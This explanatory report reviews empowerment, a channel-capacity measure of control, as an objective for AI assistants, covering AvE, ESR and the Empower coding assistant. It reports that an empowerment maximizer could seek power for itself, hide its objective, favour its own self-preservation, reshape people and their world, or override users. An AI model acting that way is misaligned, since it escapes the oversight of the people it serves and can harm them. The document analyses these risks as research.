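# Maximizing human empowerment versus holding it at a reference level

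## What empowerment measures, and two ways to make it an AI's objective

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, proposed it as a general way to score how well placed an animal or a robot is, whatever it needs. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI systems that serve people, because these systems seldom know what those people want. Such a system can still look after what a person is able to do, either by trying to expand the person's options or by only trying not to disturb them. Researchers disagree about which of these a capable system should do.

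In this report, "the assistant" means the AI system, whether it is a robot, a program or something far more capable than any person. An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants usually relies on goal inference, which means guessing the person's goal from their behaviour and then helping with it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists several reasons why the guess may fail: people pursue their goals badly, don't know their goals, or change them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that relies on goal inference wrongly settles on B. A robot that attends to the person's options opens both B and C, so it helps without knowing where the person is heading. It leaves A shut because A is too small for the person, and D shut because D leads to the same place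 as C.

But it needs a way to score options, and the number of open doors is the wrong score because opening D would count as much as opening C.

### From counting moves to counting bits

Empowerment builds on the everyday intuition that it is better to have more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in the house, and without working out how owning one would affect their life. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule when they prefer positions that leave them more legal moves. Klyubin and colleagues started from this idea but saw two problems with counting available actions as a general measure. Several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. A companion paper by Klyubin, Polani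 and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, illustrates the first problem. Someone with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived outcome has no control, whereas someone who can reliably force the world into one of two distinguishable conditions can choose between two futures.

Information theory deals with both difficulties, at the price of a few definitions. A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, and the *horizon* is the number of steps between the first action and the moment at which one looks at the result. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about something before one observes it:

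H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and a certainty has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a person's actions A and a later state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. The difference is large only if many outcomes are possible and the person's actions determine which one occurs. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls these two conditions variety and controllability.

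Mutual information still depends on how often the person takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure of what someone could do, so they took the largest value that the mutual information can reach under any pattern of actions whatever. Communications engineers already had a name for this maximum. It is the *capacity* of a channel, the most information that a receiver can obtain about what a sender sent. Here the person is the sender, the sequence of actions is the message, and the state n steps later is the signal that arrives. The empowerment of a person in state s, with a horizon of n steps, is therefore

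E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s)

where p(a) ranges over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

When every action has one certain outcome, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(Sₙ | A) is zero and the formula reduces to H(Sₙ). This entropy is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person can choose between.

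### A house with four rooms

Suppose a resident standing in a hallway can walk into any of four rooms, with one action for each room. The resident's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With sixteen rooms it would be 4 bits. Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit, so a fifth room adds 0.32 bits to a house of four, while a seventeenth adds only 0.09 to a house of sixteen. Losing one of two rooms lowers empowerment from 1 bit to zero, but losing one of sixteen lowers it by just 0.09 bits. A kitchen counts the same as a broom cupboard, because only the number of rooms the resident can reach matters.

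Now let there be only two rooms, and let a faulty lock send the resident into the wrong one 10% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes a disk drive that works in the same way: it flips each bit with some fixed probability, a set-up known as the binary symmetric channel. Its capacity is 1 minus the entropy of the error. For an error rate of 0.1 that entropy is

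0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469

and so the resident's empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A lock that fails one time in ten thus destroys nearly half of the single bit that two rooms would otherwise provide. What remains is worth a perfectly reliable choice among roughly 1.4 rooms.

If the faulty lock failed half of the time, the resident's choice would make no difference to the outcome and empowerment would be zero. If it failed every time, empowerment would return to a full bit, since a resident who understood the lock could reach either room by asking for the other. Empowerment therefore measures how tightly outcomes depend on actions, not whether people get what they ask for. The figure of 0.53 bits also doesn't describe a single walk down the hallway, on which the resident has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the wrong place. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge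 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that a capacity is strictly a statement about coding over many repeated uses of a channel.

### What the number depends on

Empowerment is in a sense a property of the resident's situation, but someone has to specify several things before it can be computed.

The horizon is one of them. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring cells can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Klyubin and colleagues give its empowerment as 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. They also computed values for a maze of ten cells by ten. With a one-step horizon, these range from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflect only the walls right beside the agent. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent locked in a small room with walls a step away could therefore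 score the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": for an agent that can reach everything, no place is better than any other. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found that empowerment was nearly uniform across a grid world at 32 steps. They replaced the single horizon with a sum over many horizons that gives less weight to the longer ones.

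The choice of horizon affects what an assistant has reason to do. Suppose the assistant cuts a new door that lets the resident reach a fifth room in one action instead of two. The door raises the resident's empowerment over a horizon of one action but not over a horizon of a day, since the resident could have reached the room anyway. An assistant using the longer horizon would have no empowerment-based reason to cut the door or to leave it open.

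A second choice is how finely to tell states apart. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on their open grid and let the agent push it. When the agent's sensor recorded the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two routes to the same cell could now leave the box in different places. When the sensor left the box out, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, although the agent could physically do the same things in both cases. In the house example, suppose the resident can leave a lamp on or off in whichever room they enter. If the lamp counts, there are eight possible results and 3 bits. If the only thing that counts is which floor the resident is on, and each floor has two rooms, the resident has 1 bit.

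Klyubin and colleagues drew this line at what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might observe that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect, that ability doesn't count toward the patient's empowerment. Later work leaves more to the designer. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) include in their definition a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state count, and they note that an agent need not care about its whole future state. When the agent is a person and the assistant's designer picks the sensor, the designer is in effect deciding which parts of the person's life are worth having control over. Counting everything would not solve this. Salge and colleagues consider a sensor that records every action an agent has ever taken. Each sequence of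 actions then leads to a different state, so empowerment is again the same everywhere.

Empowerment also depends on the set of actions. Actions with the same effect count once, which is why door D added nothing. The founding definition has the person choose the whole sequence of actions in advance, without seeing what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead let each action depend on what has happened so far, because a person watches the world while acting in it. This can raise the value but never lower it. They also make explicit that the channel from a person's actions to later states runs through the assistant, an issue that didn't arise in the single-agent papers. How much the resident can do therefore depends on how the assistant will behave. If an erratic assistant, rather than a faulty lock, sent the resident into the wrong one of two rooms 10% of the time, the resident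 would again have 0.53 bits.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment, as defined so far, doesn't depend on what the resident actually does. In a house of four rooms, a resident who has gone to the kitchen every day for thirty years, and will do so tomorrow, still has 2 bits of empowerment. The measure ignores behaviour by design, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare to removing whatever controls an agent's behaviour and studying the "empty shell" that is left. The pattern of actions that attains the maximum is used only to score the state, and nobody expects a person to follow it.

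*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* departs from the tradition on this point. It defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between a person's actions and future states under the person's actual behaviour, with the assistant behaving as it actually does:

effective E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with near futures more likely than distant ones. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later moments. Because the objective is a sum over time, the assistant should care about the person's influence in the future as well as now.

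Over a single step in the house, a resident who chooses the four rooms equally often has an effective empowerment of 2 bits, which is the maximum. One who goes to the kitchen 70% of the time and to each of the other rooms 10% of the time has 1.36 bits. The resident with the thirty-year habit has 0 bits. For one step from one state, effective empowerment can never exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over all patterns of behaviour, including the resident's actual one.

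The reason for the change is largely practical. A program can estimate effective empowerment from records of what people do, whereas estimating the maximum requires knowing what would happen if they behaved in ways nobody has observed. According to the paper, another advantage is that an assistant will help people reach states they are inclined to reach and waste no effort on the rest. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programmers. In that paper's account, someone typing routine, predictable code has little empowerment at that moment, because the keystrokes carry little information about what the program will become. A coding assistant should therefore write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

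But the two quantities can differ greatly. Adding twelve rooms that the resident never enters raises empowerment from 2 bits to 4 but leaves effective empowerment unchanged. Ignoring unused options may seem sensible for spare bedrooms, but it is less sensible for a fire exit, which the resident strongly wants to keep despite never having used it.

### The two objectives

In most of the early work an agent raises its own empowerment. To obtain an objective for an assistant, one has it act on someone else's, as Shah and colleagues do with what they call an altruistic agent. The *absolute objective* is then an instruction to make the person's empowerment as large as possible:

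maximize E

Designers usually add empowerment to another objective. Du and colleagues train their assistant on the reward R = R_original + c × E, where R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's empowerment, and c ≥ 0 sets its relative weight.

The *relative objective* scores empowerment by comparison with a reference level, E_ref. In its simplest form the assistant pursues some task and pays a penalty for any departure:

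maximize R_task − λ × |E − E_ref|

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. This penalty is two-sided, because gains cost as much as losses. A one-sided penalty replaces |E − E_ref| with the larger of zero and E_ref − E, so that only losses count. The idea comes from research on impact measures, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe as attempts to keep AI systems conservative by penalizing deviation from a baseline. They add that the best-known impact measures look at what an assistant's actions foreclose from the assistant's own perspective, and do not measure human capability. The formula above applies the same kind of penalty to the human's options. It leaves open where E_ref comes from, which might be what people had at the start or what they would have had without the assistant. One can also put another measure in place of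 E, such as Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power, which counts how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably.

The house shows where the objectives agree. Take the resident's original 2 bits as the reference level, and set λ to 1.

| What the assistant does | E, in bits | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the four rooms as they are | 2 | 0 | 0 |
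| Opens twelve more rooms | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Closes two of the four rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes two rooms and leaves a faulty lock on the others | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

All three scores penalize the closed rooms and the faulty lock. They differ on the twelve new rooms, which the absolute objective rewards, the two-sided penalty penalizes and the one-sided penalty ignores. Without a task to pursue, an assistant under either penalty gets the best possible score by doing nothing. An assistant under the absolute objective can always score higher, since a house of 1,024 rooms would provide 10 bits and a larger house would provide more. Schneider and colleagues observe that an agent's empowerment can rise when the agent moves to a better state or when something changes the agent or its environment, so an assistant could move a resident, change the resident or change the house.

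Critics of the absolute objective argue that a powerful assistant would keep changing the world, and perhaps the people in it, as long as it could still increase human empowerment. The relative objective has been criticized because an assistant might hold the world close to the reference level and block changes that people want.

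## The case for maximizing human empowerment, and the assistants built on it

People who want an assistant to maximize human empowerment start from the difficulty of inferring goals. An assistant that acts on a guess may guess wrong, and helping someone towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping. Sometimes there is no right guess, because human preferences may be ambiguous or even contradictory, as Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) observe in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They propose that an assistant should instead provide whatever is useful for almost any goal, and options seem the obvious candidate. A resident who can reach four rooms is usually better placed than one who can reach two, whether the plan is to cook, sleep or read.

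According to the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals will pursue similar subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with nearly everything. Safety researchers usually cite this hypothesis as a reason to fear capable AI systems. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead reason that if nearly every agent benefits from these subgoals, an assistant can help a person whose goals it doesn't know by making the subgoals easier to reach.

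They draw support from a 2019 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It compares two actions that lead to separate sets of future states. If the first set has the same structure as part of the second, the second action is better for most goals. Suppose the resident's hallway forks, with one room down the left branch and three down the right, and nobody who takes one branch can come back. An assistant that knows nothing about the resident's tastes can treat the appeal of each room as an independent draw from the same distribution, which gives a three-in-four chance that the favourite room is on the right. If the assistant can clear only one branch, it should clear the right. But the theorem counts possible goals and doesn't show how common each one is among actual people. A resident whose favourite room is on the left gains nothing from the other three. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept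 that there is no guarantee in any single case.

The absolute objective also has the practical advantage of needing no comparison point, and some comparison points give odd results. For example, a resident who is locked in one room when the assistant arrives has 0 bits of empowerment. If the reference level is the starting state, the assistant gets no credit for unlocking the door under a one-sided penalty, and loses credit for it under a two-sided penalty. Under the absolute objective, the assistant unlocks the door.

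### Three measures in place of Asimov's laws

An early proposal of this kind came from robotics. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, share the aim of these laws but object to stating it in words, because robots of the time could not understand a word such as "harm" and even lawyers disagree about what it covers. Language models now follow written instructions well, so the first difficulty is out of date, but the second remains. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasted their "bottom-up" path with top-down attempts to define how artificial agents should behave.

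Salge and Polani replace each of Asimov's three laws of robotics with a channel capacity. The three capacities differ only in whose actions are the channel's input and who observes the output.

| Measure | Whose actions | Whose later observations | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | First: do not harm people or let them come to harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Second: obey people |
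| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third: protect yourself |

One of their simulations shows how the first measure can produce protective behaviour. A laser blocks a person's path but doesn't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far from both the person and the laser, its position makes no difference. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore steps into the beam when the person is close enough to use the gap, without needing a specific rule about lasers.

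The second measure, transfer empowerment, keeps the robot where the person can influence it. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a set distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because the person can turn the robot on or off by stepping forward or back. It also rises if the robot responds consistently to the person's movements, and Salge and Polani suggest that people could then learn to direct the robot with gestures. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall where transfer empowerment rises, because control over the robot's position is limited and the person's share comes out of the robot's.

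The three measures still have to be combined. A strict ranking won't work, because some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the robot would never attend to anything else. A weighted sum requires choosing weights, and it can reverse Asimov's order. In a dungeon game that Salge and Polani discuss, enemies threatened both the player and a computer-controlled companion that acted on such a sum. The companion escaped its own death first, while the player took minor damage, and only then rescued the player. Salge and Polani think the player might well prefer to take a small wound and keep the companion. They conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if computed over a long enough horizon, because it should give a robot reason to stay responsive, and to stay intact since a destroyed robot can't protect anyone. If they are right, the absolute objective needs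 no supplement, but it also gives the robot a motive for self-preservation.

Salge and Polani do not offer their measures as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they name the horizon as a critical limitation. Environmental laws, for example, aim to prevent later damage by restricting what people may do today. An assistant with a horizon of a few seconds or minutes would count such a law only as a loss of options. The mathematics allows longer horizons, but the computation grows dramatically with each added step.

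### From robots to superintelligence

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, extends the idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area. Cannell argues that such a system could be safe without a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

In the essay, Cannell argues that at least one of four claims must be true. The first is that agents in realistic environments do not converge on seeking empowerment. The second is that an approximate drive for empowerment is no use in building general AI, and the third is that general AI will not learn models of itself and others. Cannell finds these three implausible, which leaves the fourth claim, that an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes. A selfish system would predict possible futures, locate itself in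 each, estimate its own empowerment there and choose the plan with the highest value. An altruistic system would follow the same steps but locate people and estimate their empowerment instead. Cannell infers that research on either design will advance the other, and that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers humans applies equally to one that empowers itself.

Estimating a person's empowerment is harder for a system than estimating its own. The system has direct access to its own actions and sensors, but, as Salge and Polani acknowledge, it must pick the person out of the environment and model what that person can do and perceive. A designer also has to decide which parts of the person's world count. One reader of the essay commented that, despite being a human-level intelligence with a concept of empowerment, they had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a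 pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replies that the AI would not have to learn the concept from examples, since designers would build empowerment in as its core objective. That answers the worry about learning the concept, but someone still has to decide what the formula should count for a turtle or a person.

Cannell also responds to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimizes it. Cannell argues that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all goals begin by gathering knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so maximizing a person's empowerment today is the same as serving their long-term values, whatever those are. This is true only until the person uses what they have gathered. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a boat, for example, behave alike until they buy. Cannell concedes that a pure empowerment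 objective gives up some short-term satisfaction for long-term capacity, and suggests using learned human values for the short term, which is one reason for the "almost" in the title.

A second concession, which matters more for safety, is that an altruistic AI would at first seek power for itself, because power would help it to empower people later. Early on, people could not tell it apart from a selfish system by what either said or did. The convergence that is supposed to make the objective safe therefore also makes it hard to check that a system has that objective. Cannell proposes tests in sealed simulations and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings.

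Cannell cites as early evidence the experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose system is one of four research systems that put the idea into practice between 2020 and 2025. The first three are now dated; they ran in grids, video games and simulated kitchens, and none used a language model. In all four, researchers found the true capacity too hard to compute beyond the smallest worlds, so they substituted something easier to compute, and each substitute changes what the assistant favours.

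### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues built the first of these assistants, Assistance via Empowerment, in 2020. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward was R_original + c × E.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks hem in a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal square. The person can't move the blocks, but the assistant can, and it observes everything except the goal. The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements in which the person and the blocks end up. This is close to the real definition because chance plays no part in the outcomes of moves on the grid. They compared this assistant with several versions of goal inference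 over 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

| Assistance | Person trapped in the centre: success (mean steps) | Person trapped in a corner: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
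| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Cheaper substitute for empowerment | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

With a short and correct list of goals, inference was just as reliable as empowerment and got the person from the centre to the goal in about half the steps. With a long or wrong list, it failed about half the time when the person started in the centre. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the versions that failed often look better than they were. The failures all happened because an assistant that was unsure or mistaken about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clue, so the two remained stuck. Du and colleagues note that switching to the empowerment objective at that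 point would free the goal, because moving the block away gives the person more places to go. A better inference method might also have helped, since waiting next to a block is some evidence of what the person wants.

Du and colleagues needed a faster method for real people, so their substitute for empowerment simulates a handful of random action sequences from the current state and takes the variance of the final positions. They reason that someone with many options will end up in widely scattered places. However, variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Sixteen rooms spaced a metre apart along a corridor provide 4 bits of empowerment, and the variance of the resident's final position is about 21 square metres if all the rooms are equally likely. Two rooms at either end of a 20-metre corridor provide 1 bit and a variance of 100 square metres. Random disturbances such as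 gusts of wind can also scatter a craft's final positions without giving its pilot any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes the same noise in every state.

The researchers tested the empowerment bonus on Lunar Lander, a video game where players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's inputs. It did not observe where the flags were and had only the player's last 20 inputs to go on. Twenty people practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 with each of two copilots, one with the bonus in its reward and one without. The researchers varied the order of the copilots and did not tell players how they differed. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). In earlier trials with simulated pilots, the bonus raised the success rate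 of a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference to a pilot that tended to repeat its last action.

The players' impressions were less clear. They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Some players said the craft was steadier but that they had less command of the side thrusters. This fits what the bonus measured. Player and copilot steer the same craft, so the spread of its final positions reflects what they can do together, without separating out the player's share. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

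### Preserving another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn by watching, without the simulator that Du and colleagues' method requires. They gave it three possible measures of the choice available to a "leader", the agent it helps. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader actually behaves. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and it takes the least computation of the three.

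If each action always leads to the same state, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the resulting state. If outcomes are uncertain, entropic choice is higher, because it doesn't subtract the noise. Suppose a resident picks each of two rooms half the time, but a broken lock opens one of them at random whatever the resident picks. Empowerment is then zero, but entropic choice is 1 bit, the same as if the resident had full control, so an assistant that maximized entropic choice would have no reason to repair the lock.

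Two small tests on a grid showed another problem, which is that an assistant with a short horizon can fail to help the leader or even get in its way. In the first test, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the second, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end passage, so the assistant only has to stay out of the way. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the assistant passed both tests. With a short horizon, it left the door shut in the first test. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, it stood at the mouth of the passage in the second test and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few moves. Over a longer horizon, a dead end limits the leader's options only slightly, since there is time to walk out again.

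Du and colleagues' method was even more sensitive to the horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and stayed clear of the passage only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests. A designer who must choose the horizon in advance therefore needs some idea of how far away the things people want are likely to be, which means already knowing a little about their goals.

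The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents can eat an apple only by standing on different sides of it. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice helped about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants shielded a leader from pursuers, and the leader was caught less often when they were trained on its immediate choice than when they were trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that choice provides a signal at every step, whereas the leader's reward arrives mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. They also tried a non-spatial task, in which an assistant divides three kinds of resource between two consumers with different tastes. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time under random division and 7 to 8% of the time under the choice measures, which matched an assistant that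 knew their tastes.

Two details of the experiments weaken these results somewhat. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers computed the assistant's reward directly from the leader's decision rule instead of having the assistant estimate it from observation, so those games did not test learning by watching. The researchers also slowed down two of the three pursuers so that differences would show up in a day of training.

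### Estimating influence from experience

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) maximizes effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about future states. This is difficult to estimate without a model of the world. The paper's method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates it without one by comparing two predictions.

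It trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. The first network takes the current state together with the person's action and the assistant's action. The second takes the same things without the person's action. The third takes a later state. Training is contrastive: it adjusts the networks so that the lists match closely when the later state really did follow, and match poorly when the later state comes from some other moment. After enough training, the degree of match reveals how much more likely a later state g is in that situation than in general. Subtracting the second network's match from the first's cancels the general likelihood and leaves, up to a constant,

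log [ P(g | state, both actions) / P(g | state, assistant's action) ]

This quantity measures how much knowing the person's action improves the prediction. Suppose a resident chooses four rooms equally often and now heads for the kitchen. The probability of the kitchen is 1 if the action is known and 1/4 if it isn't, so the ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. If the resident always goes to the kitchen, both probabilities are 1 and the result is zero. The assistant receives this quantity as its reward at every step. A version that considered only the present step did much worse.

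On the block-moving grid with two blocks, ESR did as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate people's play. The scores below are average rewards in three kitchen layouts.

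| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR comes first in all three layouts, but reward inference was a weak opponent here. A random assistant did about as well as reward inference in two layouts and far better in the third. ESR beat the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the human cook put an onion into a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a nearly full pot stood elsewhere. Finishing the fuller pot would presumably have been quicker, but the objective encourages following the cook's lead because that gives the cook's action more effect.

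No real person took part in these experiments. The method also requires the assistant to observe every action the person takes, which is easy in a game but difficult in a home or office.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea of maximizing human empowerment to language models in 2025. When a coding assistant suggests a long stretch of code, it tends to begin well and then make a wrong assumption that the programmer has to undo. Their method, Empower, teaches an assistant where to end a suggestion.

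The method makes each training example by cutting a finished program at a random point. A language model assigns probabilities to the text after the cut, without access to the problem the program is meant to solve. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold of 2^−η, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that text. Suppose the next five pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The running product is 0.83 after four pieces and 0.50 after the fifth. With η = 0.32 the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer.

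The link to empowerment is that the information a programmer's next keystroke carries about the future program can't exceed the uncertainty about the keystroke itself. Predictable keystrokes therefore carry little information, but unpredictable ones don't necessarily carry much. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and still have almost no effect on what the program does. So the method can identify text that the programmer may safely hand over, but it can't distinguish an important decision from an arbitrary one.

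Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems with simulated programmers. These were larger language models that could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few words of their own. The figures are the shares of problems solved. The last column gives the best result from any other version of the same assistant, such as the untrained model or one trained on continuations of fixed length.

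| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower won every pairing, though its lead in the second row is about the size of the statistical error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. A gain of that size appears only in the first row, against a version trained to write the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which solved 9.7% of the problems. Against the best alternative, the gains range from 10% to 151%. These comparisons show which assistant helps more, but they don't measure how much any of them helps, because none includes a simulated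 programmer working alone.

In the second test, 18 people each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and the untrained model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew the order of the assistants. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, against 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. There was no significant difference in how relevant they found the suggestions.

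This is evidence that programmers like an assistant that holds back, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason. Empower made fewer suggestions than its rival, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long, 44 characters against 82, so people might like any assistant that interrupted them less. The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, η = 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its probability falls to about 6%. Ellis and colleagues chose it because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. They measured preference, acceptance and deletion, but did not report whether participants solved more problems.

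### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

Experiments like these can show that an assistant helps in a particular game. The claim that empowerment helps people with whatever they want is more general, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem in support of it, which the paper describes as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. It considers a person whose goal comes from some distribution of possible goals and who usually, but not always, picks the better action. For a sufficiently long horizon,

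√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward across the possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, β measures how consistently the person picks better actions, and e is the constant 2.718. Rearranged, the inequality means that average reward is at least (e/β) × √E.

So the theorem guarantees a minimum average reward, and an assistant that raises E raises that minimum, but not necessarily the reward itself. Suppose β equals e, so that J is at least √E. An assistant that brings E to 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. Another that brings E only to 0.04 guarantees at least 0.2, but the theorem doesn't rule out the person obtaining 0.9 with its help. An assistant that maximized E would still behave like the first one. The minimum also grows slowly, since doubling E raises it by only 41%.

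The proof depends on two assumptions. One is that a person is equally likely to want any state of the world. In reality, far more people want to reach a kitchen than a broom cupboard, and most conceivable arrangements of a house appeal to nobody. According to the paper, the argument can work for other distributions of goals if one adds a correction for the states that people are more likely to want. But to make that correction, a designer must know roughly what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

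The other assumption is that every state can be reached from every starting point, for at least some behaviour of the person and the assistant. This rules out irreversible losses, such as a death or a house burning down for good. The proof seems to need the stronger assumption that every state stays reachable under the assistant's actual behaviour. An assistant that held a door shut forever would violate this stronger assumption, even though a different assistant could have opened the door.

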